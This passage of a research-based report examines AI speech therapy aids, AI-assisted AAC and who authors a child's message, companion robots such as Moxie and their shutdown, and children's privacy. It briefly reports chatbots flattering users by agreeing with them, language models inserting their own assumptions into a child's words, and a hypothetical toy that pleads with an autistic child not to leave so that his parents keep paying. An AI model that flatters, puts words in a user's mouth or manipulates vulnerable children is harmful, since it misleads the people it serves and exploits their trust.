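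Another of its tools monitored 100 children at childcare centres for three months and was 90% accurate at identifying which were at risk of a language delay. That figure can be misleading, because if 8 in 100 children had a delay, a tool that flagged nobody would be 92% accurate. A tool that was right about 90% of the children with a delay and 90% of those without one would catch about 7 of the 8 and wrongly flag about 9 of the others. That could still be useful if a clinician assessed the flagged children, but not if parents took the result as a diagnosis.

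The institute's PaiCoach gives feedback to parents instead of children. Three families of autistic children with limited speech recorded 473 videos of themselves reading together. One user, described in University at Buffalo's *Helping Kids Find Their Voice*, reads with her four-year-old son most evenings. The AI scored the parents and commented on particular moments. For example, it praised a question about the book but reminded the parent to wait a few seconds for an answer. An advantage of coaching parents is that the child practises with a person from the start and never hears a mistaken correction from the AI. Early results suggest that parents improved and children responded more, but a study of three families with no comparison group can't show that PaiCoach was the cause.

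### How the evidence compares with that for autism

The evidence is stronger for autistic children than for children with speech sound disorder or DLD, though still limited. It includes randomised trials with 60 to 80 children, some with more than one comparison group. The best randomised evidence on AI practice for speech sound disorder is Conner's study of 23 children. For DLD, no randomised trial of a language-model chatbot appears to have reported results. There is no shortage of technical work, however. Dadgar, Ennis and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-driven technologies for managing pediatric speech and language therapy*, found 30 studies of speech recognition and related methods in therapy for children's speech sound disorders.

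Speech sound disorder should be easier to study than social communication, because a listener who doesn't know which treatment a child received can judge whether the child says r correctly in a new word. Clinicians have already run trials of a useful size. In *Rhotic Generalization Is More Rapid in Biofeedback Than Motor-Based Treatment*, Preston, Hitchcock and colleagues randomly assigned 108 children aged 9 to 15 to one of two treatments for r, one of which included visual feedback on their speech. A trial of AI practice could use the same measures, with a comparison group that practised just as much without AI.

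### Stammering

It is unclear whether anyone has run a controlled trial of AI practice for children who stammer. Zhou and colleagues excluded these children from their review. Results from speech sound disorder are a poor substitute, because a child who stammers usually knows the word and can make its sounds, but repeats them, stretches them or gets stuck before they come out. Software that writes down only the intended words, as the competition's word models did, leaves out the stammering that a therapist needs to hear. Software that treats silence as the end of a turn interrupts the child when she is stuck.

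Rewarding fluency can also encourage children to avoid words they expect to stammer on. A girl who expects to stammer on "milkshake" might ask for juice instead, and the app would praise her fluent sentence even though she had not said what she wanted.

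## When AI supplies a child's words

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) lets a child communicate now, whether or not she ever learns to speak. Language models can make this faster by suggesting words or turning a few tapped symbols into a sentence, but the sentence may contain things the child never meant. The main study of such help with minimally verbal autistic children found that parents and children talked more, but could not establish how often the children's choices matched what they meant.

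### Why AAC is slow and how AI speeds it up

People speak at 125 to 185 words a minute, while AAC users typically manage 12 to 18 (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025, *I, Robot?*). At 15 words a minute, an eight-word remark takes 32 seconds, and by then classmates have usually moved on. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) gives rates as low as 2 words a minute, especially for people who can't use an ordinary keyboard or touchscreen and select letters with their eyes or a switch. All these figures are for people who can spell. A child who uses symbols has to find each picture, sometimes on another page.

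The most modest help is predicting the next word or symbol. After "I want", a device might bring "drink" and "more" to the front. Prediction doesn't always save time, presumably because people stop to look at the suggestions. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) cites one experiment in which word prediction slowed some people down, and other experiments in which predictions from language models let people reach up to 30 words a minute.

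A language model can also expand heavily abbreviated text into full phrases. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) describes SpeakFaster, a program that does this. Two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a paralysing disease that mostly affects adults, typed 29–60% faster with their eyes when using it. Nineteen people who did not use AAC needed fewer keystrokes when they used it by hand on a phone, but their speed changed little. Expansion therefore seems to help most when each selection takes a lot of effort.

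The most ambitious systems suggest whole replies based on what is happening around the user. If a grandmother asks about a birthday party, a device that hears her could offer "I liked the cake" and "It was too loud". In *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication*, Lacosse, Tano and McNamee (2026) simulated something similar without human users. They gave a language model mainly the first letters of the words in a message and asked for five guesses. When the model also had details of the scene and the speaker's mood and purpose, one of its guesses had the right meaning up to 88% of the time, about twice as often as without those details. A language model had written those messages, which may have made them easier for another model to guess. For opening remarks that people had written, the best result was 73%.

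AI can also give a device a more personal voice. Frisch and colleagues describe building one from recordings of the user or, if there are none, blending other people's voices to produce a particular accent. This matters to a nine-year-old whose tablet speaks in a middle-aged adult's voice. But a more personal voice will also make the tablet's sentences sound more like hers, whether or not she chose the words.

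### "No", "park", "dog"

Suppose a seven-year-old autistic girl taps "no", "park" and "dog". A language model could turn this into any of these sentences:

- "I don't want to go to the park, because of the dog."
- "There was no dog at the park."
- "We can't take the dog to the park."

The first is a refusal and perhaps a sign of fear, the second is news, and the third is about a rule. If her father hears the wrong one, he might cancel an outing she was looking forward to, or take her to a place that frightens her. A device could give her several chances to prevent this:

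1. It says each word as she taps it and keeps the three symbols on the screen, so she can delete one she pressed by accident.
2. It shows the possible sentences with a picture for each, such as a girl staying at home or a park with no dog in it. She can listen to each one quietly before anyone else hears it.
3. She confirms a sentence by tapping it and then pressing a separate "speak" button.
4. She changes it by adding or swapping a symbol. If she adds "scared", the second and third sentences become much less likely.
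5. She rejects all three with "something else", which brings new suggestions, or "just my words", which makes the device say "no, park, dog".
6. After the device has spoken, she can still press "that's not what I meant".

Some children could not use all of these controls. In *Helping or Homogenizing?* (2025), trainee speech-language therapists used AI to choose vocabulary for imaginary children, including an autistic seven-year-old boy who understood about 25 words and used about 10. A boy like him can't approve a sentence he doesn't understand. AI might still help an adult prepare a few useful words about a photo of him playing with his sister, but it should not put those words into sentences for him.

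### AACessTalk

In *AACessTalk*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) tested a system that suggests words for the child to use and ways for the parent to respond. Eleven South Korean families used it at home for two weeks. The children were autistic, aged 5 to 15, and spoke little, although a 13-year-old girl could use sentences to ask for things that interested her.

Parent and child share a tablet with a large button beside it. The parent speaks first and then presses the button. Based on what the parent said, a language model suggests four topic cards and four action cards, and picks four emotions from a list of 12. The cards "yes", "no", "I don't know" and "How about you, mom/dad?" are always available. The tablet reads aloud each card the child taps. The child then presses the button to pass the turn back.

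On the parent's turn, the screen shows up to three ways to continue, such as offering a choice or showing sympathy. It also displays feedback when the parent has blamed the child, corrected them too insistently or said several things at once. In one conversation, a father told his daughter that they had eaten chicken for dinner and that she should pick "chicken" next time. The system advised him to let her express herself in her own way.

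The families held 232 conversations of about four minutes each, with an average of 2.66 exchanges (one turn by the parent and one by the child). Only 74 had three or more exchanges. Choi and colleagues compare the average with "0 to 1" exchange in ordinary conversation, but that estimate came from earlier interviews with specialists and five other parents. They did not count exchanges in these 11 families beforehand, and there was no comparison group. Parents' daily ratings of how smoothly turns went and how engaged their children were improved over the two weeks.

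Part of the change was that parents waited for their children to respond. One mother used to answer for her eight-year-old son if he was slow. When she reached for the button during his turn, he stopped her, and she realised he was still thinking. Children's turns lasted about a minute on average, twice as long as their parents'. The study did not measure whether parents also waited longer or whether children took more turns when the tablet was off.

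Parents controlled much of what the children could say. They supplied the children's interests and the photographs for personal cards, and what they said during conversations determined most of the suggestions. When one parent asked a vague question about the day, the cards were unrelated to anything the child had done. Parents also received a record of the conversations every evening. The children could ask for new cards. Six started conversations by handing over the tablet with a topic open, and three found the button that ended the conversation.

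What the children meant by their choices is less clear. When a mother asked her six-year-old son how he felt after his bath, he tapped "How about you, mom?" twice. She was moved that he had asked about her. But the boy's speech consisted of repeating what others said, and he may have tapped the card because he liked its sound. Five parents sometimes doubted that their children were trying to communicate, because the children seemed to treat the cards as a game. The researchers could not get valid answers about the system from all the children, and they acknowledge that it may not have captured the children's own voices.

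The choice of cards makes it hard to judge how much a tap shows about what a child meant. If a father asks about firefighters and most of the cards are about firefighters, even a random tap will look like a sensible answer. One 15-year-old chose "scared" after flying a drone, which surprised his mother because she hadn't thought he knew the word. It is plausible that he meant it, since he was afraid of heights and looked uncomfortable, but "scared" was one of only four emotions on the screen. The researchers could have tested this by mixing real replies with random selections from the same cards and asking parents to tell them apart.

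### What AAC users want from AI

AAC users and some professionals have different concerns about language models. *Let's look before we leap*, from the AAC app maker AssistiveWare, reports that professionals fear the models will change or invent what a person says. Users are concerned about style and tone, and about people unfairly doubting that their messages are their own. A teenager who has spent two minutes choosing her words could reasonably resent a teacher who asks whether the computer wrote them.

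Most of the detailed evidence comes from adults. *I, Robot?* reports on its lead author, Weinberg, who has used AAC full-time for more than ten years. He trained a language model on seven months of his own messages, then used its suggestions for three months. He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%. The suggestions worked well when he explained his research, especially when he switched between English and Spanish, but were useless when he was rushing through an airport.

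He also once accepted a suggested sentence ending that he had not originally intended, because it was accurate and helpful. Speakers change their minds mid-sentence too, so this doesn't mean the words weren't his. But he could read the suggestion and knew whether it was true. The experience of one literate adult researcher is weak evidence of whether a six-year-old could make the same judgement.

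*Why So Serious?* (2024) reports that five AAC users, apparently all adults, were willing to accept less control in return for speed when timing was critical, such as when making a joke. If the AI guesses wrong in a joke, the worst result is usually an awkward silence. The same person may want to choose every word when telling a doctor where it hurts.

Users also worry about losing their distinctive way of talking. Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023), in *The less I type, the better*, point out that people may shift from typing their own phrases to choosing among the machine's. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) warns that AAC users could start to sound alike if many do this. Training a model on one person's messages might prevent this, but Weinberg began to avoid swearing and dark jokes because the system was recording him. A child who knows that her parents can read all her messages might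 likewise stop complaining about them.

A personalized model also needs personal information about its user. Users would find it easier to talk to a doctor if the device had their medical history, but many are wary of uploading it, according to the University of Maryland's *Stephanie Valencia explores how large language models can accommodate people with disabilities*. Weinberg's model sometimes included his religious background when it was irrelevant to the conversation. People often read his screen as he typed, so they could see suggestions he had not accepted. A friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

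### The authorship problem

The more of a message a system predicts, the less the message shows about what the child meant. On a board with 60 symbols, a child can make 216,000 different sequences of three. If she taps "no", "park" and "dog" during a conversation about a dog in the park, she is very unlikely to have chosen that sequence by accident. If a device instead offers four finished replies, a single tap shows only that she chose one over three others, and a random tap would produce an equally fluent sentence.

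When an AI system turns a child's few words into a full sentence, it can add its own assumptions about what the child means. In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play groups of four characters, one of them autistic. The model portrayed autistic characters as struggling socially and depending on others to accommodate them. The researchers did not test whether this bias affects communication aids, but an aid with the same bias might turn "no" and "play" into "I don't know how to play" when the child meant "I don't want to play with you".

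When AI turns a child's words into full sentences, listeners may also do less to find out what she means. A father who hears his daughter say "no, park, dog" will probably ask, "You don't want to go?" She can then correct him, and both learn something about making themselves understood. If he hears a complete sentence instead, he has less reason to ask.

### The warning from facilitated communication

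In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder of a disabled person who points to letters or pictures. Supporters believed that the method revealed hidden literacy in people who could barely speak. Some of the messages were long and articulate, and many families found them moving. *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014) notes that the method's validity depends on who is writing the messages.

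Researchers tested this by controlling what each person knew. For example, they put up a screen so that the disabled person and the helper each saw only their own picture. When both saw a key, a message that read "key" could have come from either. When the disabled person saw a key and the helper saw a cup, the answer showed whose knowledge had produced it. The typed answers tended to match what the helper had seen, even though the disabled person should have been able to name the key. When the helper saw no picture, few answers were correct.

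In *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi explain that helpers often did not realise they were writing the messages and were surprised by the evidence. Small, unconscious movements can guide another person's hand, much as they move the pointer in a séance. One objection to tests of who is writing is that unfamiliar surroundings could make people fail. According to *Controlled Studies*, a list compiled by the method's critics, the Finnish team tested 11 pairs in familiar places, with staff they knew and in sessions much like their usual ones, and the helpers still influenced the messages.

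Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, found no new test showing that disabled people wrote the messages attributed to them. They also describe the harm facilitated communication has done, including false accusations of sexual abuse. At least 19 professional and advocacy organisations have warned against the method.

AI-assisted AAC differs because the software doesn't hold the child's hand. A child who taps a card unaided makes that selection herself, even if the AI writes the sentence that follows. But an adult can still guide her hand. Choi and colleagues told parents not to move their children's hands to the cards, yet at least one mother did so early on, until her son refused to continue. Parents who believe there is a correct answer on the screen will be tempted to help the child find it.

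### Testing an AI-assisted message

Researchers could test an AI-assisted message in nearly the same way. They would show the child something that neither the parent nor the system knew about, let her describe it with the device, and ask someone who had not seen it what she was describing. In some rounds, they would also give the system misleading information.

| The child saw | The system was told | Message if it comes from the child | Message if it comes from the system |
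|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | There was a dog | Dog | Dog |
| A dog | Nothing | Dog | A guess |
| A dog | There was a swing | Dog | Swing |

The first row describes the usual situation at home, where the device has heard the conversation and a fitting message could have come from either the child or the system. A parent's impression that the messages fit is therefore weak evidence that they came from the child. The third row is the most informative. In practice, many messages would probably come partly from each, with the child mentioning the dog and the system adding that it was frightening.

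Each child would need several rounds. If a listener chose among four pictures in each of 12 rounds, guessing would give three correct answers on average, and seven or more only about 1.4% of the time. The child should also do some rounds with ordinary symbols and no AI. If she conveyed the picture eight times with ordinary symbols and five times with AI, the AI would be making it harder for her to communicate, even if its sentences were well written.

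Another useful check would be to leave out the right sentence sometimes and see whether the child rejects the others. If she accepts wrong sentences as readily as right ones, her approval is weak evidence of what she means, and people should not yet treat the device's sentences as hers. That result would not show that she has no language, since she might have misunderstood the task, been anxious or not wanted to play. Even if she passes with pictures of animals, she may not be able to check a sentence about her feelings.

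### Bare messages mislead too

The best reply to these worries is that a child's unaided words can also misrepresent her. The adults around her fill in the rest of a message like "No, park, dog." They also usually choose the symbols on an ordinary communication board, so she may be able to ask for the toilet but not to say that her brother is annoying. If she communicates slowly, other people may think less of her.

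Insisting on natural speech does not always make a message more authentic. An autistic AAC user gives two examples in AssistiveWare's *Intermittent, unreliable, insufficient, and expensive speech*. Someone waiting in an emergency room may automatically answer "How are you?" with "I'm fine", although it isn't true. Another person may be able to say "Houston, we have a problem" but need a device to say "I need help".

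This is a good reason not to ban AI from AAC, but it doesn't justify speaking a guess as if the child had said it. Anyone who hears "no, park, dog" can tell that something is missing, but "There was no dog at the park" sounds complete, so nobody asks what the child meant. This matters most if a child taps "man", "hurt" and "bed", because a system that turned those words into an accusation, or into a harmless sentence about a man with a sore back, could do serious damage. It is safest if the device says only the words she tapped and a trained adult asks open questions.

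### Keeping the choice with the child

Some existing designs leave more of the choice to the user. AACessTalk speaks only the cards the child taps and doesn't turn them into sentences. She can also use the refresh button or the "I don't know" card, so she doesn't have to pick something merely because it is there. Weinberg's app showed its suggestions in grey after his own text. He could accept just the first few words, ignore the rest by typing on, or turn the suggestions off.

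Rejecting a suggestion should be about as easy as accepting it. In the AACessTalk study, children chose roughly three or four cards a minute, so replacing a wrong sentence with three new symbols could take most of a minute, while accepting it would take a second. A tired child may accept the wrong sentence just because it is quicker. Frisch and colleagues suggest offering longer predictions to people who are tired or to autistic people who are overwhelmed. This would help them when they most need to save effort, but would also give the system the most influence when they are least able to object. Frisch and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested these ideas with AAC users.

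Frisch and colleagues recommend that developers measure how often users correct a prediction or accept one that is merely close enough. They also propose that users later rate how well each of their messages expressed what they meant. An older child could do this using pictures, with a therapist she trusts. With a younger child, a parent could occasionally offer an obviously wrong sentence and see whether the child objects.

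A device should also record both the symbols the child tapped and the sentence it spoke, so that a teacher or doctor can see which part came from her. That record would help settle disputes about whose words they were, but it would also preserve every complaint and secret she shared through the device. The device could store the record locally and delete it after a few days unless she or someone acting for her had a reason to keep it.

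## Attachment, dependence and products that shut down

Companies intend companion products to become part of a child's daily life, so the risks depend on how attached the child becomes and how long the company keeps the product running. Turkle and Autistics for Autistics object to such products on principle. The closure of the robot Moxie in late 2024 added the practical objection that a company can switch off a child's companion at a few days' notice. Some children were clearly very upset, but no study appears to have measured how many were, or for how long.

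### Telling attachment from routine

A child can enjoy playing with a robot without being attached to it. An attached child has a bond with that particular robot, goes to it for comfort and misses it when it is gone. A child relies on a robot when he can do something only with its help. Reliance becomes harmful dependence when it makes the child lose something important, such as sleep, friends or existing skills.

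Reliance alone isn't a problem. A girl who speaks through a tablet relies on it all day and needs it to keep working.

Routine makes all of this harder to judge in autistic children. Suppose a seven-year-old boy plays with a robot at five o'clock every day and screams when it breaks. He may miss the robot, or he may be upset because five o'clock has gone wrong, in which case he might scream as loudly about a cancelled swimming lesson. His parents could look for these signs:

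| | What they might see | How to check that it isn't only routine |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | He picks the robot over other toys | Offer the choice at a time when he doesn't usually play with it |
| Attachment | He goes to the robot when he is hurt or frightened | Ask whether another robot of the same kind would do |
| Reliance | He can calm down only if the robot helps | Warn him the day before, then try the same breathing exercise without it |
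| Harmful dependence | He gives up friends or activities he used to enjoy | Keep the rest of his day the same without the robot, and see whether he goes back to them |

His parents can't tell much from one bad evening. If they note how long he takes to settle each day for two weeks, they can see whether the distress fades as he gets used to a new routine.

Some critics treat attachment itself as the harm. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated AI toys "unacceptable" after testing three of them, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. Common Sense Media argues that children aged 5 and under cannot reliably tell AI from real people, and that toys that encourage emotional dependency undermine healthy development in children aged 6 to 12. The testers examined the toys' design but did not follow children who owned them. Their findings are a reason for caution, but they don't show how many children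 become attached or are harmed.

There is better evidence of a conflict of interest. Common Sense Media points out that when a toy needs a subscription, the child's attachment keeps the parents paying. *An eerily human-like robot called Moxie is helping kids' mental health* (Khan, 2022) reports that Paolo Pirjanian, chief executive of Moxie's maker, Embodied, acknowledged that a child who made friends and stopped using the robot was a success, but bad for business.

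### The closure of Moxie

In 2020, Embodied released Moxie, a small blue robot with an animated face for children aged 5 to 10. It later sold for $799. Moxie first led a child through a series of "missions" for getting acquainted, then told jokes, played games and chatted about the child's interests and feelings. A language model on remote servers produced much of what it said.

Accounts differ on whether Embodied made Moxie specifically for autistic children. Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* describes the robot as "specifically made with autistic children in mind". heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* refers to children "with special social and emotional needs". But Mozilla's *Moxie Robot* (2023) quotes the company's privacy information, which refers to children aged 5 to 10 in general. It is therefore unclear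 how many of the children who lost a Moxie were autistic.

In December 2024, Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that Embodied was closing and expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days. A lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told parents that:

- they would get no refund, although the company would try to give priority to people who had bought a robot in the last 30 days if anybody bought the business;
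- anyone still paying in instalments would have to deal with the lender;
- no staff would be available to help;
- the company did not know the exact day on which the robots would stop;
- its terms of service allowed it to end the service without any notice.

Embodied also gave parents a letter to help them explain the closure to their children, but the robot's own replies could still confuse a child. Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'* describes a video in which an owner asks Moxie whether to keep it on a shelf after the shutdown. Moxie says it likes the idea because "that way we can keep chatting". A child who takes language literally might have believed this and kept waiting for the robot to answer after it could no longer talk.

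### What happened to the robots

Embodied said in its notice that nobody could reproduce Moxie's online services locally, but a few weeks later it released software that let families run the robot from a computer at home. According to Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, owners had to install a final update and set up the new software before the company's servers stopped, by 30 January 2025 at the latest. Embodied offered no support and referred anyone who had trouble to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video. It also left parents responsible for using the software lawfully.

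OpenMoxie let families who could follow the instructions keep their Moxie robots working, but it may only have prolonged the uncertainty for others. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die* notes that many owners may have missed the update or been unable to complete the set-up.

A new company, Moxie Robots, then bought the rights. According to its *About Us* page, Kush Taneja, who had previously started a payments company for teenagers, founded it in 2025. The company is gradually reactivating old robots and selling a limited stock of new ones for $499 each. The service costs $39 a month or $348 a year, so a family that paid $799 for a robot in 2024 has to pay again to get it talking. About 5% of the old robots may be ineligible for reactivation because they missed an update in 2022, and owners cannot replace an ageing battery.

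The reactivated robots have no record of the children who used them before. Moxie Robots says it did not receive the old data, so each family starts again as a new customer. This protects privacy, but it may confuse a child whose robot comes back with the same face but doesn't recognize him. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) notes that when an update changes a companion's personality, users report losing a particular partner completely. Parents could prepare a child by saying beforehand that Moxie has forgotten everything and will need to learn his name.

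Like Moxie's maker, Aldebaran went bankrupt. It made the NAO robot used in many of the autism trials, so a clinic that trained its staff on NAO because of those trials could be left without repairs or updates.

### What is known about the families

In August 2026, MIT Technology Review published a report by Sara Harrison on robot companions for autistic and other neurodivergent children. According to Longreads' summary, the report finds promise in patient, always available practice, but raises concerns about whether the approach works, what companies do with the data, and what happens when a robot friend "dies". One parent quoted in the report wrote online, "My autistic child is devastated and I'm pissed." Another hoped for a couple of days to say goodbye.

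In *Rip Moxie*, Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026) analysed Embodied's public messages and owners' reactions online. They argue that companies carefully design a child's first meetings with a robot but give far less thought to the last ones. Embodied had no structured way to end the relationship, so parents had to comfort the child, work out the technology and explain what was happening. The analysis is a convincing account of what Embodied left undone, but a poor guide to how children usually reacted, because parents whose children were not upset had little reason to post a video.

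Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, studied what the public thought of the closure. They chose four online clips that showed children's distress, edited them into a four-minute video and showed it to 72 American adults. Participants blamed the company most often, but also parents, developers, marketers and government. They split almost evenly on whether the service should have to continue. Those in favor suggested robots that work without the internet, better financial planning and government guarantees, while opponents pointed to the limits on what a failing business can do and the risk of unhealthy dependency. Because participants had just watched crying children, their answers are better evidence of who people blame for such distress than of how common it was.

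Yang and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers followed 19 families with a reading robot over four years. Eighteen of the families kept the robot after their children had outgrown it. They continued to charge it, displayed it in places that mattered to them and included it in new household routines. Children can evidently keep a robot after they stop needing it, as long as it still works.

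### Why putting a robot away differs from losing it

In the Qrobot trial by Meng and colleagues, most parents who put the robot away described only brief upset, but that doesn't show that a shutdown would be harmless.

The Qrobot was still in the house and could come back. The children had owned it for up to three months, and it mostly offered stories and quizzes. Moxie was supposed to be a friend, and some children had owned one for four years. Parents in the Qrobot trial also knew what would happen and when, so they could explain it calmly, but Moxie's owners were themselves surprised and angry.

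*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments* compares company closures with the loss of a person. Illness, distance or less frequent contact often gives people some time to prepare for losing someone, but a closure can come without warning. It can also leave no possibility of reunion, and it affects every user at once. Other people may not take the grief seriously. Classmates may laugh at a boy who says his robot has died, though he would probably get sympathy at school if his grandmother had died.

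Moxie's families faced a loss that might not have been final. In December they heard that the robots would stop within days, then that they could keep them running at home, and later that a new company might bring them back. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of online communities of people who use AI companions, found that users who thought a change was reversible could get stuck repeatedly trying to fix it. The study was not specifically about children. But many autistic people find uncertainty hard to bear, so an autistic child might cope better with a definite last day than with months of not knowing whether the robot will keep working.

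### Planned endings

Researchers want companies to design how an AI companion will end before they sell it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* found that no platform had deliberately designed an ending, and proposes designs that give users closure and direct them towards other people. Jonas and colleagues propose a similar final stage for social robots, to help users detach in a healthy way.

For an autistic seven-year-old with a talking robot, a planned ending might last six weeks. The company would tell his parents first, so they could choose when to tell him. A picture calendar would then show the remaining sessions, and the robot would give the same short explanation each time: "I will stop talking on Friday the 14th. You did not do anything wrong." Sessions would become shorter, and his father would take over the bedtime story. On the last day, the boy would choose some pictures or stories to keep.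 Afterwards, the robot might still light up or dance offline, unless he found that more upsetting than a robot that did nothing.

Nobody has shown that a gradual ending would help. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, people who ended the relationship themselves showed greater closure, but they may have been less attached to begin with, or ready to move on. Some children might find six weeks of goodbyes worse than one. When a company knows it will retire a product, researchers could randomly assign willing families to a gradual ending or a single announced date, and ask parents to record their child's sleep, distress and play with other children for two months.

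A bankrupt company can't pay to wind down its service carefully, so it would have to set the money aside when it sells each robot, in an account that creditors can't reach. At the new company's subscription price of $39 a month, three more months of service would cost roughly $117, about 15% of Moxie's original price, and presumably less without the company's profit.

Consumer groups have asked for something similar for all connected products. Popular Science reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, iFixit and others wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2024, asking that companies guarantee a minimum period of support and that products keep their main functions without an internet connection. The second demand is hard to meet for a robot that needs a large language model to talk. Games, dances and recorded stories are much easier to keep working offline, and they might be enough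 to prevent a familiar robot from suddenly becoming lifeless.

### Autistic users of general chatbots

Most of what is known about how autistic people use general chatbots comes from those who write about it online. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected Reddit, X and Tumblr posts from January 2023 to September 2025 that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. A language model narrowed 6,013 posts to 3,984 that seemed relevant, and a researcher sorted those by theme. The study doesn't report the writers' ages and sometimes calls them adults, so it is not evidence about children.

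The writers described four main benefits:

- **Getting started.** One user who was stuck put everything that needed doing into ChatGPT and asked it to set priorities.
- **Calming down.** Another typed "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help" and found that the answer did help.
- **Translating.** People used it to soften blunt emails and to look for hidden meanings in messages they had received.
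- **Feeling understood.** Some recognised their own way of thinking in its literal, orderly answers.

Several of these benefits could turn into harms. One person had used ChatGPT so successfully for difficult messages that "I couldn't even send an email without running through ChatGPT", and called this "the ultimate masking". By that account, the person had lost the ability to write emails unaided, which is closer to harmful dependence than to ordinary reliance. Another user turned to ChatGPT to avoid overburdening loved ones. This may spare a tired family, but it may also keep them from learning that something is wrong.

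Writers also warned that ChatGPT tends to agree with its users, which makes it a bad judge of whether someone is autistic or ill. Others had stopped using it because of its effects on the environment or on artists' work.

Ma and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they attribute the danger to autistic users' "inability to distinguish between emotional validation and factual confirmation". They didn't test for this inability, and some of their examples are of users who clearly saw the difference and warned others about it. The posts also can't show how common any experience is. The researchers' totals of 239 for benefits and 50 for risks are numbers of different kinds of statement, not numbers of people. The headline figure of 3,984 somewhat overstates the number of first-person accounts, because the researcher later excluded posts about other people, such as an autistic husband. Nobody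 could check whether the writers were autistic, and people with little language were probably missing.

The team's suggested remedies would need care with children. One is to make users outline a task before the chatbot helps with it, so that they keep practising how to plan. This could suit a 14-year-old who asks a chatbot to write every message, but a boy who uses it because he can't get started would get stuck before he received any help. It might work better to offer him the first step and ask him for the second. Another suggestion, that a chatbot should keep sympathy separate from agreement about facts, seems useful at any age. For example, a chatbot can tell a child "That sounds frightening" without agreeing that his classmates are plotting against him.

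There is much less research on attachment in children. In *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026) describe a review of more than 30 reports and policy papers on children and AI, of which only 5.26% (probably two of 38) dealt with relationships and attachment. One of the open questions they list is how experiences differ between disabled and other children. Yang and colleagues cite research suggesting that children with neurological disorders are especially likely to treat robots as people and bond with them. If so, averages from surveys of all children could hide the group most at risk, so surveys would need to report results for autistic children and children with language disorders separately.

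### What home products record

Robots that talk with children usually send some of what the children say to other companies for processing. When Moxie launched in 2020, Ackerman reported in *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* that most processing would take place on the robot and that camera images would stay there. Mozilla's November 2023 review confirmed that images stayed on the robot, but found that recordings of the child's voice went to Google, which turned them into text. If Moxie's own software could not find an answer, part of the text went on to OpenAI. Embodied said that neither company stored it.

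Moxie turned video into data about facial expressions and then deleted the images. It also recorded whether a child hugged it and which games they played, and used this information to draw conclusions about the child's development. For an autistic child, such conclusions could be as sensitive as a clinician's notes. The microphone also picked up anyone else in range, such as a visiting friend whose parents had never agreed to it.

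Embodied asked parents to teach their children never to give personal information without permission, yet its robot asked children about their feelings. A six-year-old with developmental language disorder (DLD) may not fully understand this warning, and can hardly be expected to apply it while telling a story about her brother. Common Sense Media found that some newer toys listen constantly, which is even more intrusive.

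The closure also left parents with little control over what happened to personal data. Embodied said it would delete the data when it dissolved, but that any buyer would receive the data and decide how to use it under the buyer's own privacy policy. The new owner says it received none.

### What the rules cover

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's data online. Embodied did this through an outside verification service, and Moxie Robots uses a credit card check. Parents could later withdraw consent, but Mozilla found that Moxie would then stop working. Protecting a child's privacy would therefore have meant taking away the robot, which would be hard if the child was attached to it, so a parent's continued consent was poor evidence that they really agreed to the data collection.

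Laws on companionship itself are newer and more uneven. Yang and colleagues (2025) describe laws in California and New York that aim to protect children from AI but mainly cover chatbots, and so don't address the stronger bond that a physical robot may create. They also note that Character.AI added hourly warnings to its chatbots only after a teenager's suicide, and that the European Union's AI Act places companion AI under transparency requirements instead of treating it as high-risk. Telling users that they are talking to a machine is sensible, but it offers little protection to a four-year-old who doesn't understand what that means.

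The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses disability directly in one place, where it bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A toy that pleaded with an autistic child not to leave, to keep his parents subscribing, might fall under this ban if someone could prove the harm. The ban probably would not apply to a company that simply ran out of money. COPPA, by contrast, protects children based on age, regardless of disability.

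The rules are weakest for products that shut down. Yang and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a right-to-repair law for companion robots. European data protection law gives people a right to take their data elsewhere, but companies have done little to make this work, so a child's history with one robot can't easily be moved to another.

A rule written with disabled children in mind could require the company to announce the closure in pictures and plain sentences as well as in an email to parents. It could also cover toys that stop working during play. Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe an AI toy whose battery ran out while a five-year-old was using it. Instead of telling him to ask an adult, which would have been just as easy, the toy told him to find a charger, and he began searching the house alone.

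## Do these systems extend or replace scarce clinicians?

A clinician or parent took part in nearly every trial of a robot with autistic children, so there is very little evidence about what happens when machines replace human help. Families who wait years for an appointment may be offered a machine anyway. Whether it supplements or replaces therapy will depend largely on who pays for the therapist's time and what the law requires schools and clinics to provide.

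### How long children wait

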